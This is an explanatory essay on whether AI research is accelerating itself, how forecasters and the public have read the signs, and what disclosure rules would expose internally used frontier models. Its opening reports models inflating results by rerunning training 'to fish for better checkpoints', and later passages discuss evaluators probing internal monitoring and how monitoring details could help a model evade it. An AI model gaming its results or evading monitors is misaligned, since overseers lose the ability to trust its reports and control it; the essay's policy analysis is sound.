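Both models also exaggerated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 wrote in its working that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A research team using these models would have had to check every result. Newer models, whose training data probably included the human method, did better but still failed to match it, so they also had difficulty carrying out a good idea.

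Prime Intellect, an AI company, found much the same in another test. None of its research agents produced a fundamentally new method, although some were much better than others at choosing experiments and interpreting noisy results.

Epoch set a high bar by comparing the models with a human idea that had worked well enough to publish, since most human ideas don't work that well. A fairer comparison would give human researchers the same 3,000 hours and count their failures too. The test also used public models from the summer, while Anthropic's researchers had access to newer ones. Owen and Bye themselves describe progress as exceptionally fast and think models from a year earlier would have scored far worse.

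The two bodies of evidence are compatible, because AI can speed up research without inventing much. If most progress comes from many small changes, a model that writes code and runs experiments quickly can help people find those changes sooner. The *Technical primer* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) says that AI systems propose and test ideas in some projects, but that people set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. This reliance on people makes runaway progress harder, because their number and the speed at which they think barely change.

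This leaves the value of *p* open. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report by a policy centre at Georgetown University, traces disagreements among experts at a July 2025 workshop to different assumptions about how far automated research could go. The doubling at Anthropic could be the start of hyperbolic growth, or AI assistance could have raised *c* once, after which progress continues at a steady but faster rate.

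The equation shows how much depends on the difference. The proportional growth rate is *cA*^(*p* − 1), and when *p* is above 1, the reciprocal of that rate falls in a straight line to zero, which is the point at which capability becomes infinite. So if feedback alone raises the pace to *m* times its old level in one year, the time left is

1/(*m* − 1) years,

whatever the exact value of *p*. A pace of twice the old one leaves one year, which agrees with Cotra's own naive extrapolation to superintelligence within a year. At 1.4 times the old pace, the figure is two and a half years. The ends of METR's range, 1.1 and 2.9, give ten years and about six months.

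These dates are rough, because METR compared average rates over long periods and feedback wasn't the only cause. Frictions would also slow hyperbolic growth before it reached its end point, although Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR has so far seen no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns. But the two explanations soon lead to different predictions. If a one-off gain doubled the pace in the year to October 2026, the pace in April 2027 should still be about twice the old level, whereas hyperbolic growth should have raised it to about four times that level.

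## Would outsiders recognise the signs in time?

If AI research has begun to accelerate itself, measurements in the spring of 2027 should show it. But someone would have to publish them, and others would have to read them and draw the right conclusion. In the 2010s, two writers connected with MIRI disagreed about whether this would happen.

### Another press release

Yudkowsky distrusted forecasts in which some future event makes everyone see the truth and adopt the forecaster's favourite policy, and he doubted that AI would produce such an event. He expected most people to see no difference between the latest breakthrough and Deep Blue's chess victory over Garry Kasparov or the quiz-show win of IBM's Watson, because they would read about all of them in the same sort of press release. People who talked about robot overlords or human specialness would go on doing so. Others would worry about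 unemployment, as Keynes had in 1930, and use the worry to argue for whatever they already supported. Only the small group already concerned about AGI safety would care about it.

Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, quoted this forecast in *Will AGI surprise the world?* (2014) and offered his own. He expected policymakers and research funders to respond once prestigious AI scientists said publicly that AGI was plausibly two to six decades away. They had responded this way to ozone damage in the late 1970s and global warming in the late 1980s. But he expected the general public to "think all kinds of random stuff for random reasons".

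Muehlhauser expected leaders to know AGI was coming and still fail to coordinate well enough, because AGI is harder to forecast than global warming and more likely to start an arms race. He also saw a "worryingly non-negligible chance" that AGI would explode "out of nowhere". Mathematicians sometimes prove a theorem suddenly after decades of failure, and a single breakthrough has sometimes made a computation faster by twenty orders of magnitude.

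One commenter replied with an argument similar to Christiano's case against jumps. The first serious attempt at an algorithm often brings a huge speed-up, but usually on a problem of little economic importance, since otherwise someone would have tried sooner. The commenter admitted that mathematical problems can be solved with little warning, perhaps because most are small enough for one person. Watson had not impressed AI researchers much, and the commenter expected their opinions to reach everyone else. Educated people would then have little trouble telling Watson from an AI that was disrupting the economy, unless that AI arrived in a single jump.

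Economic disruption may be a late sign. A company can use AI to speed up its own research for months while employment and output elsewhere look normal. People who wait for the economy to change could miss the period when a warning would be most useful.

Another commenter thought people would shrug at a smarter "talking box" but panic when they saw a fleet of autonomous quadcopters working together. So far, systems that work through text and code have caused most of the alarm.

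### The fire alarm

Yudkowsky developed his side of the argument in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), which begins with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They asked students to answer a questionnaire in a room that then began to fill with smoke. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, while those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody responded, even when the smoke made them cough.

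If three students each had a 75% chance of responding and ignored one another, at least one would respond in 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%, of groups. In the experiment, at least one responded in three groups in eight, or 38%.

Yudkowsky's explanation is that each student sees the others staying calm and fears looking foolish. He argues that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door, but that people leave when an alarm rings because everyone has heard it and nobody has to feel embarrassed. He expected no equivalent for AGI, and thought people would find it socially risky to treat AGI as close until it was very close, however much evidence had accumulated.

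He added that even the people who make a breakthrough may not expect it. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and the brothers flew in 1903. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, but by 1942 he could predict roughly when his reactor would start. Both men felt that success was remote when it was two or three years away, so an AI researcher's feeling that AGI is remote is weak evidence that it is.

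Yudkowsky also described asking a panel of well-known AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one of them named a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to. The best score then was 50 to 60%. The forecast held for two years, but models reached about 90% later in 2019. The panel had been much more willing to say that AGI was far away than to name what AI would still be unable to do in the meantime.

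Yudkowsky's historical examples are one-sided because he chose people who were too pessimistic. When MetaFilter linked to the essay in 2017, one reader objected that AI had "the exact opposite problem", since it had supposedly been ten years away for longer than the reader had been alive. Webmind and OpenCog support the objection. Errors in both directions are consistent with Yudkowsky's narrower claim that researchers' impressions are unreliable, but they are not evidence that AGI is near.

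Fermi's story also suggests that people can act without an alarm. His colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10% was not a remote possibility if they might die of it, and physicists were soon withholding papers and lobbying governments. Katja Grace of AI Impacts argued in *Beyond Fire Alarms* (2021) that an alarm is the wrong model for public discussion of AGI, because groups can overcome their reluctance to act in many other ways.

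Researchers have often proposed particular achievements as signs that AGI was imminent. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving. AI has since managed all of them, but few people took any of them as the signal. According to the same page, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad could have served as an alarm only if people had widely agreed beforehand on what it would mean.

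Ignoring some of these signs was reasonable. Anyone who took Deep Blue's victory in 1997 as proof that AGI was imminent would have been wrong for nearly three decades. A warning has to come early enough to be useful but not so early that people stop listening, and nobody can time it that well without already knowing roughly when AGI will arrive.

### How forecasters have done

Dated forecasts test more directly whether people understood the public evidence. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared eighteen months of progress with Todd's own forecasts and those of several groups. Many of the forecasts came from the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly questions a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting world events).

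| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics** | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| **LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test** | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| **Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time** | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| **Share of work tasks done with AI's help** | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
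| **Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic** | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| **Solving a problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem** | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic about both tests than most of the panel, so the typical forecasts were further off than Todd's. Superforecasters and the public did worst. AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace of progress, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd reckons that a reader would have forecast well by taking what the company heads predicted for the next six months and expecting it to take six to eighteen months.

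One of Todd's explanations is that people mistook exponential growth for linear growth, even though the early scores were public. A score that starts at 2% and doubles every six months reaches 64% in two and a half years. Someone who saw only the first doubling, to 4%, and expected two more points every six months would forecast 12%.

Todd scored the forecasts in October, before many of their deadlines, which biases the results towards underestimates. Events can show that a forecast was too low before its deadline, but one that was too high can't fail until the deadline arrives. For example, Todd's own revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high, but it does not yet count as a miss. The forecasts are also related, since one unexpected acceleration would make nearly all of them too low. Neither problem can account for a miss as large as 28 years.

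Forecasts were also too optimistic on two other scorecards. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions by August, and four had failed. Those four included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Amodei's that it would write 90% of code by then. The site collects "the loudest public predictions", which are bolder than a typical expert's. It also marks each one as a hit or a miss, so a forecast that comes true six months late counts the same as one that is wrong by decades.

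AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, also predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on quantitative measures was about 65% of the scenario's pace, and a July update raised this to about 75%. Many readers had considered the scenario extreme, so reaching three quarters of its pace is further evidence that ordinary expectations were too low. The scenario underestimated revenue, giving the largest AI company $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

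Like Todd, most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026. They underestimated what AI could do much more than how quickly it would change other people's work.

In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Both dates would be later without that assumption, which excludes the possibility that it happens after this century or never. They would be earlier if the question didn't cover every occupation, because the date depends on the last one in which AI outperforms these professionals.

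The panel shows what informed people believed in April and May, before the acceleration that Amodei dated to the summer, but not whether they were right. Superforecasters have a poor record of predicting AI test results, which is a reason to expect the milestone sooner than they do. That adjustment calls for caution, though, because they have a better record on the economy, and succeeding in every occupation requires more than high test scores.

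### What staff and the public expect

In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked US adults and Anthropic staff mostly the same questions. The groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. But 91% of the staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the adults. More than half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with only 5% of US workers.

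박정환's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary, reports that the polling firm Morning Consult questioned 10,980 adults who had volunteered for an online panel, and weighted their answers to match the population. Anthropic polled 1,334 employees and did not weight the results. The adults could answer "don't know", and the analysis left out those who did, between 12 and 21% depending on the question. Counting them as people who did not expect a Nobel-level discovery would reduce the 39% to between 31 and 34%.

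Employees may expect more because they use stronger models every day. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of the staff said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of US adults. But people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to join an AI company, and employees who own its shares have a reason to believe in its future. The survey doesn't show which group is right. If Todd's scoring is a guide, the outcome will probably be closer to what the staff expect.

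The adults also expected substantial change. Sacher and colleagues put each person's answers into an economic model. The median adult's answers implied US economic growth of 5.4% in 2030, about twice the usual rate, while the median employee's implied 17.1%. Morning Consult repeated the questions in September with 7,613 adults, and the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 rose from 39% to 44%. That is a large change for one month, although a different mix of volunteers could explain part of it.

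The public also worries about AI more than it expects to gain from it. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025 and found that job loss was the most common fear in every state, held by 64% overall. In *Americans expect a jobless AI boom*, Berkowitz (2026) reports an October poll of more than 7,300 adults, who expected AI to help the economy grow but not to create jobs. Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center told Wiblin in 2025 that insiders were far more optimistic about AI than the public. Public fear therefore doesn't necessarily show that people have noticed how fast AI is improving, since insiders may have noticed it very well and still be optimistic.

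### Who changed their minds

Several people who follow AI closely revised their forecasts in late 2026. Until that summer, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

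Mathematics was a large part of the reason. In 2024 Patel had asked Amodei why language models contained so much knowledge yet made no discoveries by connecting ideas from different fields. Two years later the models were solving famous mathematical problems. Patel accepts that AI is still better at proving theorems than at coming up with theories or deep questions, but he thinks this limit matters less in AI research. A mathematician wants to understand why a result is true, whereas an AI company mainly wants to know whether a method improves its models, and it can test thousands of methods.

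Patel also relied on evidence that the companies and METR had published. Anthropic estimated that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, the top 10% of researchers by AI use went from spending about $1,000 a day on it at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 a day by the end of August. Spending measures effort rather than results, but these figures were public.

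One person's change of mind is weak evidence about AI, but it shows that an outsider could learn something important from what developers had disclosed. Patel is an unusual outsider, though, who interviews leading researchers for a living and still missed the change until it was well under way. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel responds to a reader's complaint that people who use AI at work every day see no sign of it. Patel had argued for eighteen months that models lack basic abilities to learn on the job, and agrees that they can't yet automate office work. An office worker could therefore describe AI's weaknesses accurately and still be unaware of its effect on AI research.

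Christiano argued in 2018 that progress would be gradual. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Patel's summary that Christiano now sees a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down. Christiano called for a pause in improving frontier algorithms until security and alignment catch up. The mathematician Olle Häggström responded in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026) that an imminent intelligence explosion was worth taking very seriously.

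Many of these people read one another and reacted to the same METR assessment, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgements would be. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also lists many sceptics. One commenter predicted in 2014 that experts' forecast dates would converge as AGI came near, but they haven't converged. In a debate that Patel (2026) introduced in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027, while the researcher Ege Erdil's median forecast for full automation was 2040. Either AGI is not near or, as Yudkowsky argued, experts need not agree even when it is.

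### The response of 2026

Attention to AI risk surged in September after Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could cause human extinction, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but judged current models low-risk. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left the company soon afterwards and called its culture "broken", Digital Market Reports noted in October. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

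These resignations made concern easier to express, as a student does by standing up in the smoke-filled room. Amodei's request for limits and the employees' letter in July had the same effect. OpenAI's Noam Brown had complained about hype in January 2025, but in September 2026 he told Patel that his side never wanted to underestimate AI again.

Politicians responded too. That September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) describes the bill, which has not become law. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on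 AI oversight within a year* (2026).

Yudkowsky was right that no single achievement would settle the argument. Machines passed one proposed test after another, and the public's main fear is still unemployment, as he predicted. He was wrong, at least by 2026, that only the same small group would care about the dangers of very powerful AI. Senators, the head of the UN and more than a thousand employees of the companies developing it now care too.

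Muehlhauser's forecast fits the order of events better. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most respected AI scientists, left Google to speak freely about the dangers. Hundreds of researchers and executives then signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and Britain held the first international summit on AI safety that November. But ChatGPT had appeared a few months before Hinton left, so politicians may have reacted to a product they could try themselves as much as to scientists' opinions.

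He also seems to have been right that leaders would recognise the problem but struggle to coordinate. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) describes a declaration that six countries and ten companies signed in November. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

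People can pay attention to a problem without acting effectively on it, as Muehlhauser's comparison with global warming illustrates. He thought that awareness of AGI in 2014 was roughly where awareness of warming had been in the early 1980s, and that it would spread more slowly. Most countries had signed a climate treaty about a decade later, by the end of 1992, yet global carbon dioxide emissions are now more than 50% higher than in 1990. Twelve years after Muehlhauser's post, the UN is still asking for a framework on AI.

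Whether a year is soon enough depends on whose forecast is right. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. If the risk is the same in each of the 25 months from late November 2026 to the end of 2028, the chance that it happens within the first twelve is

1 − 0.8^(12/25), or about 10%,

on Erdil's figure, and at least 28% on Kokotajlo's. The risk is probably lower at first and higher later, which would reduce both numbers. But Erdil is the more sceptical of the two, and even his forecast leaves a substantial chance that the explosion comes before a framework has had time to take effect.

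## Which disclosure rules would make a hidden advance less likely?

The UN has not yet written its framework, but California, New York, Illinois and the European Union already have laws on frontier AI. Whether those laws would expose a hidden advance depends largely on what triggers them. If a company's duties begin when it releases a model, officials may not learn about a model that the company uses only internally.

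### Why release is a poor trigger

In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expected a growing number of the most advanced systems to be used only inside the companies that built them. AI researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable staff. A model that can do their job helps the company build the next model sooner, so the leader may get further ahead by releasing less. The report recommends that a company write a system card (the document developers now publish with a new model) before using such a system internally, and share the card with cleared staff and government agencies.

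Stix and colleagues also examined more than twenty laws and bills from the United States and the EU. They found that a regulator could usually read the word "deploy" to cover more than a public or commercial release.

A disclosure rule can still fail if it defines deployment too narrowly. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) gives the example of a federal bill that two US senators introduced in September 2025. The bill would require developers of advanced AI to provide code, training data and model weights on request, but it would prohibit only non-compliant "deployment", which it defines as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody. A company could refuse to cooperate and run a powerful system internally for years, and nothing in the bill would reveal this unless an employee talked or the company released the system.

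The power to request documents helps only if officials know which company to ask and what to ask for. Customers, journalists and competitors provide the first clues about a public product, but not about an internal model. Regulators in some other industries start oversight before a product is released. American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies must submit their trial plans before they test a new drug on people.

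Internal models also change continuously. A company that sells a model needs a stable version for its customers, but it can retrain an internal one every day. Kwon and Casper point out that each change may be too small to report even when the total is large. Suppose a company reports any improvement of more than 10% on some measure, and its model improves by 5% a week. After twelve weeks the model is about 1.8 times as good (1.05^12), and the company has not had to report anything. A rule could prevent this by requiring companies to measure the change since the last report instead of since the last update.

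### What the laws require about internal use

| Law | Dates | Duties that cover internal use | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California's SB 53** | Became law on 29 September 2025; in force since January 2026 | Publish a framework that covers risks from internal use; summarise assessments of those risks every quarter; report critical incidents within 15 days | The public sees the framework; the state's Office of Emergency Services gets the rest |
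| **New York's RAISE Act** | Became law in December 2025; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | The same framework and quarterly summaries; report critical incidents within 72 hours; register every two years | The public sees the framework; an office in the Department of Financial Services gets the rest |
| **The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice** | Code dates from 10 July 2025; duties in force since 2 August 2025 | Assess systemic risks throughout a model's life; report serious incidents, even with unreleased models | Mainly the EU's AI Office |

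California and New York use nearly the same wording. Both define deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a developer must publish a report on a model only when it releases the model. Separate rules on internal use require large developers to explain how they assess catastrophic risks from that use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also review those assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company. Kwon and Casper note that neither law defines "extensively".

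The quarterly summaries are the most promising part of SB 53 for detecting a hidden advance, but they are confidential. They also contain the company's conclusions without the underlying test results, so officials cannot independently check them. In addition, the law lets a developer propose a different reasonable schedule.

The summaries cover catastrophic risks, which SB 53 defines as those where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. A model that doubles the pace of research might eventually lead to such an incident, but the doubling itself isn't one, and the company decides whether to mention it in its assessment.

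Some powerful models may also be trained with too little compute for the law to cover them. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had used fewer for most of the Claude models it released in 2026. If a company trains an internal model with fewer operations, the duties about internal use may not apply to that model, even if the company is subject to the law because of its larger models. The EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk at a tenth of SB 53's threshold, or 10²⁵ operations.

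California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers, but only employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. A researcher who notices that experiments are going much faster may not qualify. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protection in New York's RAISE Act. But New York officials will be able to use the state's register to see which developers to watch, while California's law gives officials no such information. The register won't list developers' internal models.

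SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $65 billion a year in September 2026, so the maximum fine would equal about eight minutes of revenue. A company that wanted to hide a major advance would probably worry more about its reputation than about the fine.

Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026 and takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028. Auditors could check what developers say and find what a summary leaves out, but with annual audits they might not discover an advance until almost a year after it happened.

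The EU's position is less clear. The AI Act covers a system that a company puts into service "for own use", and its exemption for scientific research probably doesn't extend to developing commercial models. Its rules for general-purpose models apply once a developer places a model on the market, but an explanatory passage treats a model as on the market once the developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Kwon and Casper think the rules therefore cover most models that companies use internally in the EU for real work.

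Yet they also expect regulators to receive only a high-level description of the company's safety process for such models, because the Code of Practice requires the detailed report when a model goes on the market. A regulator could argue that if internal use counts as being on the market for one purpose, it should also trigger the detailed report. Kwon and Casper described the boundaries as untested in January 2026.

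Congress could also override the state laws. Anthropic's leaked draft bill would have replaced many of them, but Amodei later said that federal law should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

### What a developer could usefully disclose

The laws specify little about what a report on internal models should contain. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes fifteen items. The proposal covers any model whose work affects the developer's research or infrastructure, even if customers can use it too. A definition limited to unreleased models would miss a public model that also writes the code for its successor.

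| Category | What the developer would disclose |
|---|---|
| **Capabilities** | How internal models relate to public ones; their scores on a few public tests of AI research and programming; their share of the computing spent on running models inside the company; how their abilities differ from those of public models |
| **Usage** | The kinds of task they do; how long they work without human steering; what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how |
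| **Safety** | What safeguards apply; how the company has tried to defeat those safeguards; results of tests for misaligned behaviour and for how easily people can monitor the models |
| **Governance** | Prohibited uses; rules and reporting channels for staff; which worrying behaviours the company looks for and how it would respond; how it reviews its practices; who has access |

Four items have priority for disclosure because they offer large benefits and place little burden on the company. The company would report the behaviours it looks for and how it plans to respond to them, the difference in ability between its internal and public models, the safeguards, and the share of training changes that a human expert reviews.

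The difference in ability is the most useful of the fifteen measures for finding a hidden advance, because it directly shows how far a developer's internal models are ahead of its public ones. The share of computing used internally deserves more priority than it gets. Staff start using a powerful new model long before anyone can measure its effect on research, so a sudden rise in that share could be an early warning.

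Charnock and colleagues would protect trade secrets by giving the public short summaries and showing sensitive material to regulators and trusted evaluators under confidentiality agreements. A company that didn't want competitors to know about a new training run could tell regulators first and the public a little later. It could also publish an index instead of raw figures. If the index for internal computing rose from 100 to 300, outsiders would know that internal computing had tripled, but not how many chips the company had.

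Methods for shaping a model's behaviour are usually safe to describe, because knowing them doesn't reveal a particular weakness. But a detailed description of the monitoring system could help an attacker, or the model itself, evade it.

The most informative numbers may be risky to publish, because a competitor that saw a sharp rise in a company's internal computing might race harder. Charnock and colleagues would therefore let a company share such figures only with regulators. The public would then have to rely on officials to recognise what the figures meant and act on them.

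Under the proposed schedule, developers would report whenever their internal use changes significantly, or every 90 days if that is sooner. This avoids the main problem with system cards, which companies publish only when they release something. But a developer could still understate what its models can do. Charnock and colleagues think companies have little incentive to mislead, because a written report can later embarrass them. The risk of embarrassment deters companies only if somebody eventually checks the report against what happened.

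### What outside assessors have seen

Outsiders have already examined some companies' internal systems. Charnock and colleagues mention that David Rein of METR spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security, and found several new vulnerabilities. METR published that work in March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also each gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report*, published on 19 May. The report was the first assessment of risk from internal use to cover several companies.

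The *Frontier Risk Report* covered events in February and March and reached the public seven to fifteen weeks after they happened, much sooner than an annual audit would. But METR had no legal right of access, and xAI was not among the four companies that gave it access.

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that the company has begun working with them. He also wants legislation to include embedded evaluators, risk assessments, testing and auditing, a speed limit on self-improvement, and broader measures to control the pace of AI.

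A visiting assessor mostly sees how things stand during the visit. An embedded evaluator could notice changes over time, such as staff starting to leave whole projects to a new model, or experiments that used to take a week now taking a day. But the public would not know until the evaluator published, and the company might restrict what could be published. In METR's October assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that had persuaded the assessors. A law on embedded evaluators should therefore settle in advance what they may publish without the company's consent, so that the company cannot block their most important findings.

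The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026, also calls for outside assessment. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the two-page text asks each company that trains and deploys frontier models to set up four layers of control:

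- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them too
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all the others and makes sure the company fixes any problems

Because the monitoring starts during training, the accord covers models that a company never releases. But the reports go to the company's own directors. The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the day's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord could make it harder for managers to hide an advance from the board, but people outside the company would not receive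 the reports.

### Four proposals

Kokotajlo wants developers to report publicly what their internal systems can do. Outsiders would then learn about an ability soon after the developer measured it, rather than when it released a product. The strongest objection is that the news would help competitors, who would know what is possible and might race to match it. Kokotajlo expects them to race about as hard anyway. They would also learn much less from a test score than from the method behind it.

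A developer could also avoid reporting an ability by not testing for it. A fixed list of tests would prevent this until the tests became too easy. If an internal model scores 97% and a public one 95%, readers can't tell whether the internal model is slightly better or far ahead.

Amodei proposes requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days after training a frontier model before using it to improve the capabilities of future ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, which Amodei says may become longer. The wait gives evaluators time to examine a model before it affects its successor, but the public learns nothing from the wait alone.

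Critics doubt that the wait would slow progress much. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests it in a takeoff model built by the AI Futures Project. A 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

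In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day wait inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six waits would add only 84 days, even if all research stopped during each one. Amodei had argued when he announced the wait that even a limited delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next one.

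A company could also break the rule without anyone noticing. An evaluator with a complete log of research jobs could check a random sample. If 1% of the jobs used the forbidden model, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them with a probability of

1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%.

The check fails if the company keeps those jobs out of the log, so the evaluator would also need to compare the log with the total computing used.

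Patel likes the waiting period but would add the condition that no company could use a model to build its successor until the model had been available to the public for at least 90 days. Patel thinks this would alert the public and governments, reveal alignment problems, and stop the leading company from accumulating too much power in private.

For Claude Mythos Preview, the waits would have ended months apart. Anthropic's staff could use it from 24 February 2026. Counting from that day, a 14-day wait would have ended on 10 March, and Amodei's 60 to 90 days would have ended between 25 April and 25 May. Patel would accept the public release of Fable 5 on 9 June as the start of the wait for Mythos. Anthropic could then have used Mythos for capabilities research from 7 September, more than six months after its staff first had access.

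The main objection to Patel's condition is that it pushes companies to release models that might help someone build a weapon. Patel would let a company take as long as it needs to build safeguards, provided it doesn't use the model to build its successor in the meantime. As he argues about internal models generally, monitors too weak for a public release are also too weak to supervise a model that builds its successor.

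Patel would also allow the public version to refuse to help with frontier AI research, so that foreign competitors couldn't use it to speed up their own work. This exception weakens the rule as disclosure, because outsiders could test the model on mathematics, programming or office work but not on AI research, the ability that would matter most in a hidden acceleration. Evaluators would need access to a version without the restriction.

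Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, according to The Straits Times. Under Patel's rule, the company could not use those models to build better ones during such a pause.

The AI Futures Project's Plan A goes furthest, proposing total research transparency. Taken literally, this would let outsiders follow the experiments as well as the results, so they would see an advance developing before the model was finished. The objection is that companies would lose their most valuable property, because competitors could copy for free the methods that cost them billions of dollars to develop.

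One reply is that each company would also gain access to everyone else's methods. That would satisfy a company in third place more than the leader, so governments might have to compensate the leader. Plan A is also an international proposal, so foreign competitors would have to open their research too. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that in practice it may be good to start with domestic regulation. Full transparency would be much harder to defend at that stage, because American companies would be giving their methods to Chinese companies and getting nothing in return.

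### A model finished in January

Suppose a company finishes a model on 1 January and its researchers start using it that day, which doubles the pace of their work. Without a disclosure rule, the company announces and releases the model on 1 September. The table shows what would change under each rule if the company obeyed it and the staff noticed the doubling at once.

| Rule | Research speeds up | Officials or evaluators could know | The public knows |
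|---|---|---|---|
| **No rule** | January | September | September |
| **Quarterly summaries, as in California and New York** | January | April, if the summary mentions it | September |
| **White House accord** | January | January, if the external auditor is already at work | September |
| **Embedded evaluators** | January | January | March, if they may publish |
| **Charnock and colleagues' reports** | January | January | January |
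| **Kokotajlo's public reporting** | January | January | January |
| **Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days** | March or April | September, unless evaluators are present | September |
| **Patel's amendment** | July | April | April |
| **Plan A's research transparency** | January | Before January | Before January |

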